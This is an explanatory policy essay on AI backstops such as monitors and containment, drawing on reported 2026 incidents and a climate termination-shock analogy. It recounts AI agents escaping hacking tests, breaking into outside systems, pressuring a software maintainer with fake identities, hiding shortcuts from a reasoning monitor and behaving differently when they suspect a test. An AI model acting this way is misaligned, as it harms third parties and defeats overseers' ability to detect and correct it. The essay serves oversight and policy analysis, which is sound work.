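In July 2026 an AI agent broke into some of the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the agent gained access to some internal datasets and credentials, but the company found no sign that it had altered any public models. Hugging Face's AI-assisted monitoring detected the intrusion. Staff contained it, reported it to law enforcement and used AI to reconstruct it from a log of more than 17,000 events. When the company published its account on 16 July, it didn't know whose agent it was.

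The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that OpenAI explained the breach five days later. Its models had got onto the internet during an internal test of their hacking skills and broken into Hugging Face to find the answers to the test. OpenAI (2026) added that its own security team had also noticed the unusual activity. The company had left off the safeguards it uses in its products because the test was meant to measure what the models could do without them.

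The harm was tiny compared with the 10,000 deaths that Cappelen and colleagues count as a failure, but two days after OpenAI's announcement, two members of the US House of Representatives, one from each party, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act and cited the incident as an example. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* reports that the bill would require large developers to have the technical means to throttle their systems. The incident therefore led first to a demand for another backstop, so regulators can't assume that visible failures will produce more alignment work.

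Outsiders also pressed OpenAI to explain itself. In *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (Forlini, 2026), Helen Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology called for far more detail so that people could "learn from it rather than blowing past it". When Hugging Face published a 23-page report, Fortune (2026) noted that OpenAI had added only a seven-point update and a promise to publish more in the coming weeks. OpenAI later published a full technical report. Some of this pressure arose because a victim had its own records, which OpenAI couldn't keep private.

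*Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* describes focus groups that Engagious ran with conservative and liberal Americans in July and August. In the first round, Engagious told participants that the heads of AI companies had warned of catastrophe, which liberals found fairly convincing but conservatives did not. In the second round, it told them about the Hugging Face break-in instead. The researchers saw a "sizable persuasive effect", although most participants had never heard of the incident.

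This supports the idea that a real failure can persuade people whom warnings don't. But it wasn't a controlled comparison, because Engagious changed other parts of the script at the same time. Participants in the first round had also supported the proposed policies whether or not they worried about catastrophe, so the incident may have changed beliefs more than support for regulation. Most of them hadn't heard of a break-in that the AI industry had discussed for weeks, so visible harm doesn't automatically come to the public's attention.

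### The UK AI Security Institute's July test

Later that month, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests the abilities of new AI models, including their hacking skills, caught a similar failure before it did any known harm. UK AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of one type of hacking exercise with seven models. In ten of the runs, models took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to a public software project and used fake identities to pressure the project's maintainer.

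UK AISI had deliberately given the models internet access and turned off the developers' cyber safeguards. Its general security monitoring noticed unusual data leaving its systems on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, and staff stopped all the runs within an hour. By then, the last barrier was the maintainer, who refused the code. The institute found no real-world harm, but admitted that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided and that this depended on human vigilance.

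The institute published its account a week after the alarm. UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that the institute also paused its riskiest cyber tests and resumed most testing about two months later, after restricting internet access, introducing live monitoring and redesigning the tests. Here a caught failure led to disruptive changes without a serious injury or loss. However, UK AISI exists to find such failures and has no product to sell, and it disclosed this one two weeks after OpenAI's disclosure. Nobody can tell how much attention the test would have received if the Hugging Face break-in hadn't come first.

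The disclosure also led to work on alignment. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) argues that because people increasingly use AI for long tasks without supervision, it matters why a model exceeds its limits, even if better containment would have stopped it. The institute's researchers replayed the incident in a simulation and gave Mythos 5 more and more evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, found that the model attacked in every sample even after they had added 16 pieces of such evidence. When they also added an explicit instruction not to attack, it still did so in 3 of 25 samples. When asked separately, the model often said correctly that the attack would harm a real person. Five other models from Anthropic and OpenAI showed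 a similar gap between what they said and what they did.

The evidence came from keeping the transcripts and rerunning them. There was almost no damage, so a company that looked only at damage would have learned none of this.

### How Anthropic responded

In its first public statement, quoted in Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026), Anthropic called for "a broader conversation" about how to test capable agents safely. It later shared its findings with UK AISI and published its own study, *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), alongside the institute's.

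By then Anthropic had also found failures of its own, and it disclosed three on 30 July after searching about 141,000 transcripts of security tests in which it thought Claude could have had internet access. In August it found a fourth, which had happened in January. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. The January case is a problem for the warning-sign argument. A model had broken into other organisations' systems and no backstop had hidden the failure, yet it gave no warning for about seven months. Better monitoring would have made it more visible.

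Anthropic also revised its explanation of the incidents. In July it had treated them mainly as operational failures, because the models kept saying they were in a simulation. After a closer study it concluded that the models' reasoning was biased towards whatever let them continue. Its tests before release had not revealed misalignment this severe, so it added tests for these behaviours.

Anthropic and OpenAI both announced changes to alignment as well as to their backstops:

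| Organisation | Containment and monitoring | Alignment |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Stricter network controls, monitoring of models' written reasoning, a central team for incidents | Changes to training and more alignment audits |
| Anthropic | Stronger containment and monitoring, new requirements for outside testers | New tests, more alignment training, research on how misalignment arises |
| UK AISI | Limits on internet access, live monitoring, redesigned tests | A study of why models attacked, and tests of newer models |

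These announcements don't show how much money or how many people went to each category. OpenAI did say that the stricter controls would slow its research, and it withdrew the unreleased prototype from use, but it made both sacrifices for containment.

It is too early to say whether the models have improved because of the incidents. In Anthropic's simulation of one incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5. Anthropic thinks updated training explains the improvement, but the decline in biased reasoning was part of a longer trend. UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) found that OpenAI's next model made unauthorised attacks more often than GPT-5.6 Sol had. That test came only two months after the Hugging Face disclosure, which may have been too soon for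 changes in training to have much effect.

The incidents may also have reduced outside scrutiny. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reports that Anthropic paused some external cyber tests and didn't give UK AISI its newest model before release. Pausing unsafe tests is sensible, but if a company responds to an embarrassing discovery by allowing fewer tests, it will have fewer problems to disclose because fewer will be found.

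### When disclosure can replace visible harm

A failure can prompt action only if the monitor recognises it. When Anthropic tested its monitors on its own incidents, its new live monitors caught them reliably. The ones that review a model's reasoning afterwards would have missed the worst case, because they took Mythos 5's claim to be in a simulation as evidence that nobody was being hurt. Järviniemi and colleagues warn that this kind of reasoning makes misbehaviour harder to catch. They also found that newer Anthropic models more often suspected that someone was testing their alignment, and generally didn't attack when they suspected a test. A clean record from such a model could mean that it has improved or that it recognises tests.

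Someone outside the company also needs to see the evidence, because a developer can present a blocked attack as proof that its backstop works, even though the attack also shows that the model tried. METR, an outside testing organisation, is well placed to check Anthropic's claims, because its agreement with the company gives it access to transcripts beyond those of the incidents and lets employees share confidential information with it. OpenAI also asked METR and Redwood Research to assess its models' behaviour. These arrangements are voluntary, and the companies made them after failures that were already public, so rules for reporting near misses would matter most for failures with no outside victim.

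The evidence must also show what would have happened without the backstop. A report that a monitor blocked 300 actions last month could describe 300 harmless mistakes or 300 attempted break-ins. UK AISI's replays were more informative because they showed that the model would keep attacking after it had good evidence that its target was real. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour in tests as important evidence of misalignment even when the model's output describes the situation as a simulation. Otherwise a company could dismiss almost every failure it catches as a product of the test.

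Finally, whoever receives the evidence must be able to act on it. A company's own safety team can change the training or delay a release if its managers agree, and UK AISI could stop its own tests within an hour. But Anthropic and OpenAI had no obligation to retrain a model in response to the institute's findings. When disclosure reaches only people who can't require changes, visible harm may still be what prompts those who can to act, as it seems to have done in Congress.

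When a monitor can recognise a failure, companies have little reason to leave a system unprotected so that people will notice its faults, because publishing the caught attempts can provide the same warning with fewer victims. If no monitor recognises the failure, companies have nothing to publish, and the first sign may be the harm itself. They therefore need to fund the search for such failures even when their monitors have flagged nothing for months.

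## Working out what happens if the backstop stops

If a monitor stops working, the harm it was preventing returns, and there may be far more of it than when the company installed the monitor. A sudden end to solar geoengineering could cause a similar rebound in warming, called termination shock. Climate researchers have simulated how fast the warming would return, but they disagree about how likely a long interruption is.

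### How fast the warming returns

Spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere can hold temperatures steady even as greenhouse gases build up. But the particles fall out within a year or two, while carbon dioxide stays in the atmosphere far longer. If the spraying stops, the planet warms towards the temperature it would have reached without the spraying, and decades of warming can arrive in about one decade.

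*Rapid and extensive warming following cessation of solar radiation management* (McCusker, Armour and colleagues, 2014) reports a climate simulation in which emissions stayed very high. Spraying began in 2035, brought temperatures back to roughly their late 20th-century level and ended abruptly in 2060. The world then warmed by nearly 4°C in 30 years, compared with less than 2°C over the same period without any spraying. In the first 20 years after the stop, it warmed by 1.16°C per decade, about six times the rate observed since 1975.

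Land warmed faster than the oceans. Over the first five years, summers on land warmed by an average of 3.3°C per decade, and by up to 15°C per decade in some places. A good harvest in one region has often made up for a bad one elsewhere, but fast, widespread warming could leave no region with a surplus.

*The impact of abrupt suspension of solar radiation management* (Jones, Haywood and colleagues, 2013) compared 11 climate models in a simpler scenario. Carbon dioxide rose by 1% a year, and dimming the sun offset its effect for 50 years, then stopped. In the following decade, the planet warmed on average 4.1 times as fast as it did with the same rise in carbon dioxide and no dimming. The models ranged from 2.4 to 7.0 times.

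By the end of the 50 years, the dimming was keeping the planet about 1.2°C cooler. On average, 63% of that difference disappeared in 6.3 years, adding about 0.8°C to the warming that rising carbon dioxide was already causing.

McCusker and colleagues found that the rate of warming after a stop depends mainly on how much greenhouse gas has built up. Cutting emissions sharply while a large spraying programme runs is therefore the main way to make stopping it less dangerous. If governments relax those cuts because the spraying is working, they make the warming after a stop faster.

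### How long the buffer lasts

These simulations show an extreme case, in which a large amount of cooling stops overnight and never resumes. Parker and Irvine (2018) argue in *The Risk of Termination Shock From Solar Geoengineering* that a shock requires the cooling to be large, to stop suddenly, and to stay off for many months or longer.

One analysis judges how much cooling counts as large using a proposed limit of 0.2°C of extra warming per decade. About half of the eventual warming arrives in the first decade after a sudden change, so a programme could provide about 0.4°C of cooling and stop overnight without exceeding the limit. A larger programme would have to wind down slowly. At 0.2°C per decade, ending a programme that masked 2°C of warming would take a century.

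A sudden stop also leaves time to restart, because the particles already in the air keep reflecting sunlight. About 98% remain after a week and 92% after a month, and it takes more than eight months for half to disappear. The land and oceans then take time to heat up. Parker and Irvine conclude that if spraying resumed at its old level within a few months, temperatures would hardly have risen. Particles used to brighten clouds over the sea last only days, but the planet would still take weeks to warm substantially.

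Later simulations support the idea of a buffer. Farley, MacMartin and colleagues (2024), in *Emulating inconsistencies in stratospheric aerosol injection*, modelled temporary interruptions as well as a permanent stop. According to SRM360's *What Is Termination Shock?*, a one-year interruption in these simulations reversed about 20% of the cooling, which recovered quickly once spraying resumed. Reflective's *Climate response* applies the same method to a programme that has cooled the planet by 0.5°C over ten years. Two years after the programme stopped, about 0.2°C of that cooling would be gone.

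### Whether a long stoppage is likely

Parker and Irvine think a shock is much less likely than people assume, because restarting would be cheap and many countries could do it. They use high-end cost estimates of $50 billion for aircraft and equipment and $12.5 billion a year for spraying. Even if a disaster destroyed 70% of the Chinese or US economy, either country could maintain the cooling alone for less than 1% of its remaining output. For comparison, the Second World War reduced Europe's output by 21%. An attacker would have to disable hundreds of aircraft at many airfields, and any country with spare aircraft could replace them before temperatures rose much.

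Governments could also choose to stop spraying. Parker and Irvine argue that most opponents would probably prefer a slow end to a sudden one, just as few people who oppose a nuclear power plant near their homes would want to close it by letting it melt down. If several countries could spray, one government that wanted a sudden end couldn't impose it on the others. Parker and Irvine admit that this could also leave people harmed by the spraying unable to stop it, especially if they were poor.

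McKinnon answers in *The Panglossian politics of the geoclique* that these safeguards need decades of trust between rival states and private companies. She doubts that low cost would make governments act, since they have failed to take affordable measures against climate change. Spreading the airfields around the world might not help either. If all the drones came from China and all the nozzles from Russia, an earthquake in China could still stop the programme. A complete second supply chain would at least double the cost, and its owners would have to cooperate too.

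She argues that backups could even make a shock more likely. A country with its own spare fleet could gain control of the world's temperature by sabotaging the shared system and replacing it. This is the most speculative part of her reply, because the saboteur would risk retaliation and would suffer the shock too if its own fleet failed. Her point about supply chains is stronger, since it holds even if every government means well.

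The two sides are closer than the tone of the reply suggests. Parker and Irvine say a resilient system would be fairly easy to build, but they don't say anyone would necessarily build it, and they mention New Orleans and Fukushima as places where people didn't take enough precautions. McKinnon argues that planners have no right to assume everyone will cooperate when a mistake could be catastrophic and would mainly harm other people, but she doesn't claim that the worst case is likely.

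Tang and Kemp (2024), in *A Fate Worse Than Warming?*, worry about disasters that would both stop the spraying and prevent anyone from restarting it. A solar storm as strong as the one in 1859 could damage aircraft, satellites and power grids around the world at once. Tang and Kemp cite estimates of 0.46% to 20.3% for the chance of such a storm in the next decade or so. A nuclear war could cool the planet for a while by blocking sunlight, but the planet would then heat up rapidly without the spraying.

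They also doubt that governments would act quickly just because it was worth the money. By one estimate, three billion extra doses of COVID-19 vaccine would have cost at most $120 billion and brought $17.4 trillion in benefits, yet production stayed too low.

A small yearly risk also adds up over a long programme. Tang and Kemp cite a model in which the chance of an accidental nuclear war between the United States and Russia is 0.9% a year. If that figure were right and stayed constant, the chance of at least one such war would be about 36% over 50 years and 60% over the century it would take to end a 2°C programme safely. One model is weak evidence for the exact number, but a backstop that has to run for generations needs more than a low risk of stoppage this year.

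Parker and Irvine accept that a global catastrophe could stop the spraying. They point out that farming and healthcare would break down too, so solar geoengineering wouldn't be unusual. That is true, but survivors who had lost their farms and hospitals would be even less able to cope with rapid warming. Tang and Kemp limit this concern to the very largest disasters and the heaviest spraying. Both pairs agree that stopping a programme would be much safer if it were masking little warming.

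### The same calculation for an AI monitor

Suppose a company's agent attempts 100 seriously harmful actions in its first year, and each would cause an incident if nothing stopped it. Customers' use of the agent triples every year and its alignment doesn't improve, so harmful attempts triple too. A monitor catches 95% of these attempts.

| Year | Incidents with the monitor | Incidents without it |
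|---|---|---|
| First | 5 | 100 |
| Second | 15 | 300 |
| Third | 45 | 900 |
| Fourth | 135 | 2,700 |

After two years, customers suffer 45 incidents a year, fewer than half of the 100 they would have suffered at the beginning without a monitor. But if the monitor failed, incidents would rise twentyfold, to 900 a year. Managers who count only incidents could miss this risk and think they have the problem under control.

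Losing the monitor multiplies incidents by twenty in every year of the table, because the monitor always lets one attempt in twenty through. The number of extra incidents grows from 95 in the first year to 855 in the third. A monitor that caught 99% of attempts would let only nine through in the third year, but losing it would multiply incidents by a hundred.

The better monitor is still useful. Over the first three years, the 95% monitor cuts incidents from 1,300 to 65. Even if it failed for a month in the third year, the three-year total would be only about 136.

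The comparison is less favourable if the company expanded only because it had the monitor. Suppose it would otherwise have kept use at its original level, with 100 incidents a year, or 300 over three years. If the monitor failed for more than about 3.3 months in the third year, customers would be worse off than if the company had never installed it.

Alignment work reduces the shock the way emissions cuts do. If it halved the rate of harmful attempts per task each year, there would be 225 attempts in the third year instead of 900. Losing the monitor would still multiply incidents by twenty, but they would rise only from about 11 to 225. To keep attempts at 100 a year while use tripled, the company would have to cut the rate per task by two thirds every year.

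The AI case differs from the climate one in two ways. First, there is no buffer, because a monitor that has stopped working blocks nothing. At 900 a year, incidents would start at two or three a day. Second, the company can stop the agent, whereas nobody can quickly remove the greenhouse gases from the air. A serious shock would therefore happen only if the company didn't notice that the monitor had failed or kept the agent running anyway.

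The monitor could stop if the cloud service that runs it went down or a supplier withdrew the AI model it uses. A new manager might also see 45 incidents a year and a large bill for monitoring, and turn it off to save money. Parker and Irvine expect governments to avoid a sudden stop partly because everyone would understand the damage, but a manager who has never seen the figure of 900 would not know how much damage to expect.

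Tang and Kemp's concern about shared causes applies here too. A hacker who broke into the company might disable the monitor and give the agent harmful instructions at the same time. A misaligned agent might disable the monitor itself. In either case, the monitor would be most likely to fail just when the agent was most dangerous. A spare monitor would help only if the same attack couldn't disable it.

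### A monitor that gets worse without anyone noticing

A monitor can also fail gradually while it appears to be working. Many monitors read the reasoning that an AI model writes before it acts, and they become less useful if the model stops writing down what it is doing.

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a small training run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty to a model's written reasoning. The penalty was for taking shortcuts, which are ways of getting a high score without properly doing the task. The model could avoid the penalty either by taking fewer shortcuts or by not mentioning them.

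It mostly learned not to mention them. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives the results, which Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes:

| What Google measured | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Open discussion of shortcuts, judged by the words in the reasoning | Fell by 61% |
| Features of the model's solutions that are associated with shortcuts | Rose by 26% |
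| Share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them | Rose from 11.2% to 36.4% |

In a similar run that hid the model's reasoning from the grading process, discussion of shortcuts stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the silence. The run wasn't part of any model Google released, and a shortcut on a training task is much less serious than a break-in. But a monitor that reads reasoning would have the same problem with either.

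Suppose the model took 1,000 shortcuts at the beginning, and a monitor caught every one that the model mentioned. It would have caught 888 and missed 112. If shortcuts rose by 26%, as the signs in the solutions suggest, there would be 1,260 by the end. The monitor would miss about 459 of them, roughly four times as many as before. Someone who counted only the model's mentions of shortcuts would think the model had improved.

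The company with 900 harmful attempts a year could be misled in the same way. If its monitor's catch rate fell from 95% to 80%, incidents would rise from 45 to 180, but blocked attempts would fall from 855 to 720. A manager who looked only at the monitor's records would see 16% fewer attempts and might credit the alignment team. Customers would eventually report more incidents, though many might go unreported or take months to be discovered. The company could find out sooner by regularly testing the monitor on known harmful actions.

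Some weaknesses are present from the start. Cheng points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro, an earlier Google model, is better than any current model at controlling what it writes in its reasoning. Nobody knew this when Google released it, because the test that measures the ability didn't exist yet. A monitor's developers may therefore have trusted the model's written reasoning more than they should have, though the result doesn't show that the model hides anything.

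The main reason for optimism about solar geoengineering also doesn't hold when a backstop fails gradually. A buffer of several months is useful because people would know that the aircraft had stopped flying and could start replacing them. If a monitor stops catching a certain kind of attack without anyone noticing, nobody will start work on a replacement.

### When stopping the AI is costly

A company that does notice can stop the agent, but this may cause a second kind of shock, because everyone who relies on the AI system suddenly has to manage without it. If hospitals use it to schedule operations or banks use it to process payments, the operator may hesitate to switch it off. UK AISI had no customers who needed its hacking tests to continue when it stopped them in July, but a company would find it harder to stop an agent that runs its payroll.

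Dependence on an AI system can delay its shutdown. As a made-up example, suppose an operator suspects that its system is badly misaligned, and expects $1 billion of harm if the suspicion is right and the system stays on. If shutting it down costs $10 million, the operator should do so once it thinks there is more than a 1% chance that the suspicion is right. A few years later, so many businesses use the system that shutting it down costs $300 million. The operator can still do it, but should now wait until it thinks the chance is more than 30%.

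The potential harm will probably grow too, since a more widely used system can do more damage. If it also grew thirtyfold, to $30 billion, the operator should still stop at 1%. Dependence therefore makes the operator more hesitant only when the cost of stopping grows faster than the potential harm from continuing. This could easily happen with a system that does essential but fairly harmless work, such as translating hospital records. It is less likely with a system that can move money or write software without supervision.

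Stoppages of other infrastructure suggest how large the cost could be. Tang and Kemp mention the ship that blocked the Suez Canal in March 2021 and caused losses of roughly $6 billion to $10 billion. Two months later, a cyberattack shut down a US fuel pipeline, and the attackers received a ransom of about $5 million to restore service. People will evidently pay criminals to end a stoppage, so an operator might well take some risk with a suspicious AI system to avoid one.

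The cost also depends on how soon the harm begins. SRM360 contrasts solar geoengineering with a power grid, where people feel a failure almost immediately. Tang and Kemp suggest that an AI system might one day manage the particle spraying. If its operators stopped trusting it, they could switch it off and have months to replace it before temperatures rose much. The operators of an AI system that balanced supply and demand on a power grid might have only minutes to replace it.

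Parker and Irvine propose ending a programme slowly if people no longer want it. That works for spraying if the programme is safe enough to continue for a while, but it works badly for an AI system that the operator suspects of being misaligned, because the system could do serious damage during the months it took to wind down. The system might also work out that its operators planned to replace it, which would give it a reason to resist if it wanted to keep running.

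The two shocks can also happen together. Suppose the monitor fails in the third year and will take ten days to repair. If the agent keeps running, it will cause about 25 incidents. At $200,000 each, the damage would total about $5 million. Stopping the agent for those ten days would cost the company $3 million, so stopping is better overall. But if customers bear half of the damage, the company expects to lose only $2.5 million by continuing, and it may keep the agent running without a monitor.

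### A checklist for losing a backstop

Someone deciding whether to rely on a backstop can estimate the shock of losing it. The last column gives answers for the company in its third year.

| Question | What to find out | Example |
|---|---|---|
| What is the backstop masking? | How many harmful attempts the AI makes, including those the backstop blocks | 900 attempts a year, of which the monitor blocks 855 |
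| How fast is that growing? | How quickly use is growing, and whether harmful attempts per task are rising or falling | Use triples each year and the rate per task stays the same |
| What could stop the backstop? | Outages, attacks, budget cuts and changes in the AI, and whether the same event could also disable the replacement | One cloud provider runs both the monitor and its spare |
| How long would replacement take? | The time to notice the failure plus the time to fix it, and whether the AI can stop in the meantime | 30 days to notice and 10 to fix |

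The number of extra incidents is roughly the number the monitor normally blocks each day multiplied by the days until a replacement is working. The company's monitor blocks about 2.3 a day, so a 40-day failure would cause about 94 extra incidents. A year later, after use had tripled again, the same failure would cause about 281.

In this example, noticing the failure takes three times as long as fixing it. If the company noticed within a day, the number of extra incidents in the third year would fall from 94 to about 26. If it also stopped the agent as soon as it noticed, the number would fall to two or three, but customers would have to manage without the agent for ten days.

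## Designing a backstop that keeps the reason to align

Whoever builds, funds or requires a backstop can attach conditions that keep the developer working on alignment. Seven conditions would help, each by addressing a different way a backstop can do damage. They vary a lot in cost, and some work badly without the others.

### Set a minimum standard for alignment

The most direct way to stop a company from cutting alignment work is to set a minimum standard that its alignment has to meet without the backstop. In the alignment-effort model, a company that believes its backstop catches 90% of failures cuts its work to 2.3 units, and its alignment then fails 10% of the time. If a regulator required alignment alone to hold failures to 1%, the company would have to do 4.6 units of work.

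| Share of failures the backstop really catches | Risk if the company cuts its alignment work | Risk with the minimum standard |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1% | 0.1% |
| 50% | 5% | 0.5% |
| None, because it fails on the same tasks as alignment | 10% | 1% |

With the standard, the public gets the full benefit of the backstop. The 0.1% figure assumes that the backstop works as well on the tasks where alignment fails as it did in testing. The last row shows the risk if alignment and the backstop always fail together, the possibility Dung and Mai warn about. In that case the backstop doesn't help, but the standard still keeps the risk at a tenth of what it would otherwise be.

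The standard raises the company's total cost with a 90% backstop from 3.3 to 4.7, because the company can no longer cut alignment freely. That is still 0.9 less than the 5.6 it would pay with no backstop, so it has a reason to install one that costs less than 0.9 to run. It would turn down a backstop costing 1.5, which it would have bought without the standard. In this model the public is no worse off as a result, because a company without a backstop does 4.6 units of alignment work anyway and the risk is 1% in both cases. Tsoy finds a larger downside, because strict minimum standards in that model reduce profits, which could slow the adoption of AI or drive the provider out of the market.

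To check the standard, testers can run the agent in a closed environment with the monitor switched off. To be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 1%, they would need about 300 tests in a row without a failure, or about 30,000 for a rate below one in 10,000. The tests have to resemble real work, and the agent shouldn't be able to tell that they are tests. Both conditions are hard to meet, so the testers should compare their results with the number of harmful attempts the agent makes in normal use, including those the monitor blocks.

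A standard can also be too low or cover the wrong failures. Allowing alignment to fail 10% of the time would change nothing in the example, and a standard that covered only rude answers and broken code would require only work that customers already pay for. Guest and colleagues similarly recommend that governments and foundations fund the alignment work that reduces large-scale risk most relative to how much it increases usefulness, because public money spent on usefulness might replace money developers would have spent themselves.

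### Have outsiders measure the backstop

The 5% risk in the table arises because the company overestimates its backstop. Someone outside the company should therefore measure how much the backstop catches, and report a range as well as a single figure.

If testers try 100 attacks and the monitor stops 90, its true success rate against attacks of this kind is probably between 83% and 94%. Anywhere from 6% to 17% of attacks could therefore get through, so the number of incidents is uncertain by a factor of three. If testers try 1,000 attacks and the monitor stops 900, the range for the success rate narrows to between 88% and 92%.

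A company can protect itself by planning on the low end of the range. In the model, a company that assumed the backstop would catch 83% would do 2.8 units of alignment work instead of 2.3. Its risk would be 1% if that assumption was right, and 0.6% if the backstop caught 90%.

The range accounts only for chance variation in the sample, though, not for attacks that nobody thought to try. Some testers should spend their time looking for new ways past the monitor, and they should report results on very technical tasks separately.

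Good testers are scarce. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, a policy paper from a US advocacy group, calls for independent checks on developers but notes that no private market for such checks exists yet. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticizes a blueprint that OpenAI published in June for being much vaguer about how to measure risk, where to set thresholds and who would do the assessing than about stopping states from passing their own laws.

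There may be little time to design a backstop that preserves developers' reason to align AI. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the White House's SI Force, a body concerned with superintelligent AI, has told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by 31 December. If developers rush to hire, they could end up with auditors who mostly repeat what the company tells them. Auditors also have a reason to please the company that chooses and pays them.

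### Publish what the backstop catches and repair the cause

A monitor's records are good evidence about alignment, but only if other people can see them. The company should publish how many seriously harmful actions its agent attempts per million tasks, and give auditors the transcripts.

The number of caught attempts is misleading without the catch rate. Suppose one company's monitor catches 90% of attempts and another's catches 20%. If the first catches 90 attempts and the second catches 30 over the same number of tasks, the first company's agents made about 100 attempts and the second's made about 150, yet the second company has the lower count. Publishing raw counts would punish the first company for monitoring more closely, and might lead it to monitor less.

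The company should also find out why its agent made each serious attempt and fix the cause. If it only blocks that particular action, the agent may try something similar that the block doesn't cover. To test the fix, the company should replay the situation and several variations with the monitor off, much as UK AISI did after its July incident, and see whether the agent still misbehaves.

This requirement can backfire if the company trains its agent until the monitor stops raising alerts. The agent may learn to avoid detection, as the model in Google's accidental training run learned to stop mentioning its shortcuts. The company should therefore keep at least one detector whose results never influence training, and use it only to check whether repairs have worked.

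Investigations take staff time, and detailed reports could help attackers. A company can reduce the risk from attackers by giving auditors full transcripts and publishing only totals and causes.

Rules for reporting AI incidents are uneven. After its models broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI told both European regulators and the public, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*. The article also mentions assessments suggesting that US state laws may be poorly suited to such incidents.

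### Tie wider use to alignment

Some people want backstops because they allow wider use of AI. In an article on the AI Kill Switch Act posted by the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, a group that supports the bill, says that "brakes are the reason cars go fast". He means this as an argument for backstops, and it may well be a good one. But it also describes risk compensation, in which people take more risks because they have protection, so someone should decide in advance how much a company may expand its use of AI because it has a backstop.

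In the bank transfer example, the company gives its monitored agent riskier jobs, and harmful attempts rise from 10 a year to 120. A regulator who limited only incidents, to one a year, would allow this once the monitor caught 99.2% of attempts. But if the monitor failed, customers would face 120 incidents a year. If the regulator also limited attempts, the company would have to align the agent better before giving it the riskier jobs.

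The company could list the uses it wants to add, such as bank transfers or working overnight unsupervised, and agree with the regulator on the alignment results each one requires. Guest and colleagues' licensing proposal would give the regulator the power to enforce the agreement.

The advice to keep the ability to correct a bad deployment also supports giving each permission an end date. If permission to make bank transfers lasts a year, the company must produce new evidence to renew it. Without an end date, the regulator has to prove that something has gone wrong, and by then thousands of businesses may depend on the agent. Even with an end date, a regulator may renew permission on weak evidence because stopping the agent would be so disruptive.

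The main drawback is delay. A bank that could have used the agent safely may have to wait months for results, and some of its customers may turn to a less careful developer in the meantime.

### Keep the layers separate and rehearse losing one

A company can make its agent and monitor less likely to fail together by training them on different data, assigning them to different people and running them on separate computers. Dung and Mai argue that research should often favour a technique that fails under different conditions from other techniques over a more reliable one that fails under the same conditions.

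Another suggestion is to keep some alignment methods in reserve. For example, a developer could prepare a training method that makes AI systems less likely to resist shutdown, and switch to it if they began to resist. This fallback keeps alignment research going because somebody has to develop the spare method and keep it up to date.

The company should also rehearse the loss of each layer. It could disable the monitor in a closed environment without telling the staff and time how long they take to notice. It could switch the agent off for a day and see whether anyone can still run the payroll. The checklist for losing a backstop would then use these results instead of guesses.

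With those numbers, stopping the agent for a one-day exercise would cost the company about $300,000. If the exercise taught staff to notice a failed monitor in one day instead of 30, it would prevent about 68 incidents the next time the monitor failed, avoiding $13.6 million in losses at $200,000 each. Counting harm to customers, the exercise would be worthwhile if the monitor had more than about a 2% chance of failing before the next exercise.

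Separate systems are expensive to build and maintain, and they may still share an unnoticed weakness, such as a common supplier. Drills can also mislead, because staff who know the date will be ready and an agent that recognises a drill may accept shutdown only because it is a drill.

### Describe the backstop accurately

In the geoengineering experiments, optimistic descriptions weakened support for emissions cuts the most. A company can avoid describing its monitor this way by reporting the catch rate with its range, the tasks on which the monitor does worst, and how often the agent still attempts something harmful. At the budget meeting, "the monitor stopped 90 of 100 test attacks, but the agent still attempts serious harm ten times a year" would be more useful than "our customers are now protected".

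This condition probably costs companies the least, although an honest company may lose sales to a rival that boasts, which is a reason to apply the same rule to everyone. It is also probably the weakest condition. The evidence on optimistic descriptions comes from members of the public reading about the climate, and an executive who wants to save money can still cut alignment work after reading a balanced memo. Accurate wording is worth requiring, but it can't replace a minimum standard.

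### Charge developers for relying on it

A backstop reduces the company's reason to align its system because a caught failure costs the company almost nothing. A charge for each caught failure would restore some of that reason. If the charge is f, the alignment-effort model becomes

Total cost = ((1 − b) × L + b × f) × e^(−A) + c × A

The company now pays L for a failure the backstop misses and f for one it catches. It adds alignment work until the chance that alignment fails equals c / ((1 − b) × L + b × f). With L = 100, c = 1 and a backstop that catches 90% of failures, the results are:

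| Charge per caught failure | Alignment work | Alignment fails | Risk to the public | Company's total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.3 | 10% | 1% | 3.3 |
| 10 | 2.9 | 5.3% | 0.53% | 3.9 |
| 50 | 4.0 | 1.8% | 0.18% | 5.0 |
| 100 | 4.6 | 1% | 0.1% | 5.6 |

A charge of 10, a tenth of the loss from a missed failure, nearly halves the risk. A charge of 100 brings alignment work back to 4.6 units, but the company then pays as much as it would with no backstop, so it has no reason to install one voluntarily. High charges therefore suit backstops that the law requires or the government provides, while voluntary backstops need a lower charge. For example, a government team that stopped a runaway agent could bill the developer for the response.

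Instead of fining the company, a regulator could require it to stop giving its agent that type of task until it had investigated the failure. The pause would cost the company money, and the investigation would produce the repair.

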